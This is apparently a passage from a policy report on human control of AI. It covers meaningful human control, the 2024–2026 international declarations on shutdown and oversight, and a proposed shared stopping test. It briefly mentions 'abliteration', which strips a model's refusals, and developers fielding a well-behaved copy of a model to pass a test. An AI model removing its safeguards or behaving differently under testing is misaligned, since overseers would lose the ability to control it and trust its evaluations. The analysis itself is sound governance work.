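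The OECD's three remedies, which are to override, repair or safely decommission a system, suit faults of different sizes. If a bank's lending software wrongly refuses one applicant, a loan officer can override the decision. If it refuses nearly all self-employed applicants, the provider has to repair it, and if no repair works, the bank should decommission it. The word "safely" matters most for decommissioning, since people may depend on the system. The principle is only partly achievable for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them.

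### Meaningful human control

The idea of meaningful human control comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human orders. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the term to a 2013 report by the campaign group Article 36. By 2014 the idea was a central theme of UN talks on these weapons.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven later set two conditions for meaningful human control. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) try to make these conditions usable for engineers. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation. The paper compares this to a thermometer, whose mercury follows the temperature but not the humidity. A soldier's surrender is a reason to hold fire, so a weapon that responds only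 to heat and movement fails this condition.

Under the tracing condition, the system's behaviour must be traceable to at least one of its designers or users who properly understands both the technology and its moral significance. A commander who launches a weapon without knowing that it can't recognise a surrender does not meet this condition, but a designer who does know may be accountable for what the weapon does.

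These conditions can give a different result from TS 8200. A weapon that halts immediately on its operator's command but can't recognise a surrender is controllable under TS 8200, yet it fails the tracking condition. An airbag isn't controllable under TS 8200, because it inflates within a few hundredths of a second and nobody can intervene. It still meets the conditions for meaningful human control, because it responds to the reason people have for wanting it and its engineers understand how it works. A treaty that required the power to intervene would therefore prohibit different weapons from one that required meaningful human control.

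Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also propose that a person's responsibility should match her ability and authority to control the system. Courts and regulators could apply this test without settling many philosophical questions. In one of the paper's examples, a manufacturer advertises how well its car drives itself, but the driver has to supervise it constantly and the car never checks whether she is paying attention. If the car gives three seconds' warning to a driver who needs seven, it is unfair to blame her for the crash, even if the manual names her as the supervisor.

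The concept has been less useful in diplomacy. Liu and Xu write that it has no universally accepted definition and is not part of international humanitarian law, and that the United States has criticised it as subjective and ambiguous. American military policy instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which is hardly more precise. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, China listed several features of the weapons at issue, including that nobody can terminate them once they have started. A weapon with an off switch would fall outside this description, even if it finished its attack before its operator could react.

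### What governments have agreed

| | Who joined | Who stayed out | What it obliges them to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear statement, November 2024 | The United States and China | Russia, among others | Keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control, as a political promise |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, July 2026 | 38 founding members, including China, Russia, Indonesia and Kazakhstan | The United States | Set up and support the organisation |
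| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | 20 countries and the European Commission at first | The United States and China | Nothing binding |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Six governments and ten companies at first | The United States, China, Google and Meta | Have shutdown mechanisms and share information, as a political promise |
| UN Secretary-General's call, November 2026 | Not open for signature | Not applicable | Nothing |

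US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022.

The two countries' promise covers the final decision to launch but not the information behind it. Suppose warning software tells a president that missiles will land in 12 minutes. His analysts need 8 minutes to check the radar data, and he needs 5 to decide. That adds up to 13 minutes, so he has to skip part of the check and rely on the software. A human still makes the decision, but under conditions in which people tend to trust machines too much. Neither country can inspect the other's command system to see how much it relies on AI. The promise is still worth having because two rivals accepted the same limit, and both have a strong reason to respect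 it, since a mistaken launch would probably destroy the country that made it.

According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), representatives of 29 countries signed the World AI Cooperation Organization's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July, the day before Xi's speech. Chinese state television reported eight more signatures at the end of the month, including those of Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania. Mchunu's *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), a newsletter post about a ministry briefing, reports that China's legislature ratified the agreement in November and that the Foreign Ministry counted 38 founding members.

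This is the only one of the five based on a treaty, but its declared aims have little to do with stopping AI systems. The ministry describes an independent organisation that promotes cooperation and steers AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a group of communications authorities in former Soviet countries, adds wider access to AI technologies and services to these aims. Neither summary mentions inspections or a duty to be able to shut a model down.

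For many members, access may be more urgent. China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026) links the organisation to the wishes of developing countries and the aim of bridging the "AI divide". A strict testing standard is of little use to a government that has no laboratory able to test large models and no help building one. The organisation could eventually write standards too. In 2025 a Chinese official said it would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

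On 21 September 2026 the leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission declared that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, published by the President of the Republic of Finland, they ask companies for mandatory testing before deployment and for independent evaluation. They also ask UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross a capability threshold. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 21 countries had joined a day later.

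Kazakhstan signed both this call and the Shanghai agreement, so countries do not have to choose between the two groups.

The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) came out of a meeting that President Macron hosted on 9 November. The Canadian Prime Minister's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits the company Sakana AI.

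The developers that signed the Paris Call promised to be able to shut down the models "within their control", including those still in training or used only by their own staff. In this respect the Call goes further than the AI Kill Switch Act, which would probably not cover a research model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion. The promise excludes downloaded copies of open-weight models, because these are outside the developers' control. The developers acknowledge the danger of "abliteration", editing a model's weights to remove its tendency to refuse harmful requests, but they promise no particular remedy.

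Like the AI Kill Switch Act, the declaration sets no time limit for a shutdown. It has no penalties, and developers have to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacks teeth. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting, but the United States did not sign.

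The French and Dutch texts list "verification" among the urgently needed results, while the Canadian text omits it. This may be a drafting slip, and neither version sets up any means of verification. In a more useful passage, the signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format. If those findings included stopping times, outsiders could compare OpenAI's 35 seconds with its competitors' figures.

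On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). A Secretary-General can bring governments together but can't compel them to agree, and Guterres's term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to pursue the deadline. A year seems very short, given that governments had still not agreed on what meaningful human control means more than a decade after the weapons talks took it up.

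### Could Brussels, Beijing and Washington accept one test?

Governments could share a test of controllability without agreeing on a pass mark. Testers might start an agent on an ordinary job, send a stop order at a random moment and record how long the agent takes to stop acting on outside computers. They would repeat this many times and hide some of the trials in normal work. A system that stops in 35 seconds would pass in a country that allows a minute and fail in one that allows five seconds.

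This seems technically feasible for models that run on their developers' servers. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues more generally that limits on developing and deploying the most advanced AI can be verified and independently audited. TS 8200 already provides a vocabulary that standards bodies from all three places helped write.

Experience with computer security suggests that countries find it easier to agree on a common text than to recognise each other's certificates. Under an arrangement called the Common Criteria, more than 30 countries, including the United States and several EU members, recognise one another's security certificates, mainly for basic levels of testing. China has adopted the underlying standard as a national one but has not joined the arrangement, so a German certificate does not count in China even though the two countries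 use practically the same text. Similarly, the EU and Japan recognise each other's approvals of self-driving cars under UN Regulation No. 157, but neither the United States nor China belongs to the agreement behind it.

The difficulty is that countries would have to trust whoever tests their models. A tester who sees only the public version of a model can't rule out that the developer has prepared a well-behaved copy for the test, so a serious test requires access to servers and logs. In June the US government barred foreign nationals from even using two of Anthropic's models. It would be very unlikely to let Chinese inspectors examine the computers that run them, and the Chinese government would be just as reluctant to admit American inspectors.

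Each country could instead have its own laboratories run the common procedure on products sold there. The developer would still pay for three tests but would not have to design three products. This benefit is smaller than that of full recognition but much more realistic.

A common stopping test also faces legal obstacles, which vary by jurisdiction. The EU would first have to cite the test in its Official Journal. Article 14 of the EU AI Act also requires human overseers, so an automatic monitor that counts as a controller under ISO/IEC TS 8200 would not be enough. European standards bodies could adopt the test as one part of their own standard on human oversight.

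Part of the problem in Beijing is that "controllable" can mean either that people can control a system or that China does not depend on foreign suppliers for it. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, cites "safety and controllability" as a principle for AI agents. It also quotes the founder of the chip company Moore Threads, who wants computing power to rest on "independence and controllability". Chinese officials could accept test results showing that an American agent stops within a second and still tell a bank to buy a domestic product.

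The United States has no federal law that requires a test of control. In September 2025 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the country rejects centralised international control of AI. The administration may find a voluntary ISO standard easier to accept than a new UN institution, because companies write much of the standard and an American body, ANSI, runs the secretariat of the committee responsible for TS 8200.

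A shared test would therefore reduce only the fragmentation that comes from incompatible rules. It would not help a customer cut off by export controls, or a supplier that a government excludes because of its nationality. Standards could add to the division if the Shanghai organisation and the Paris signatories each wrote their own and asked members to use it.

Countries that buy both American and Chinese AI agents have the most to gain from a common way to compare them. A bank in Kazakhstan choosing between the two, for example, has no common scale for doing so. It could ask both suppliers to run the same stopping test in front of an engineer it trusts, and make the result a condition of the contract. This would not require any agreement between the United States and China.
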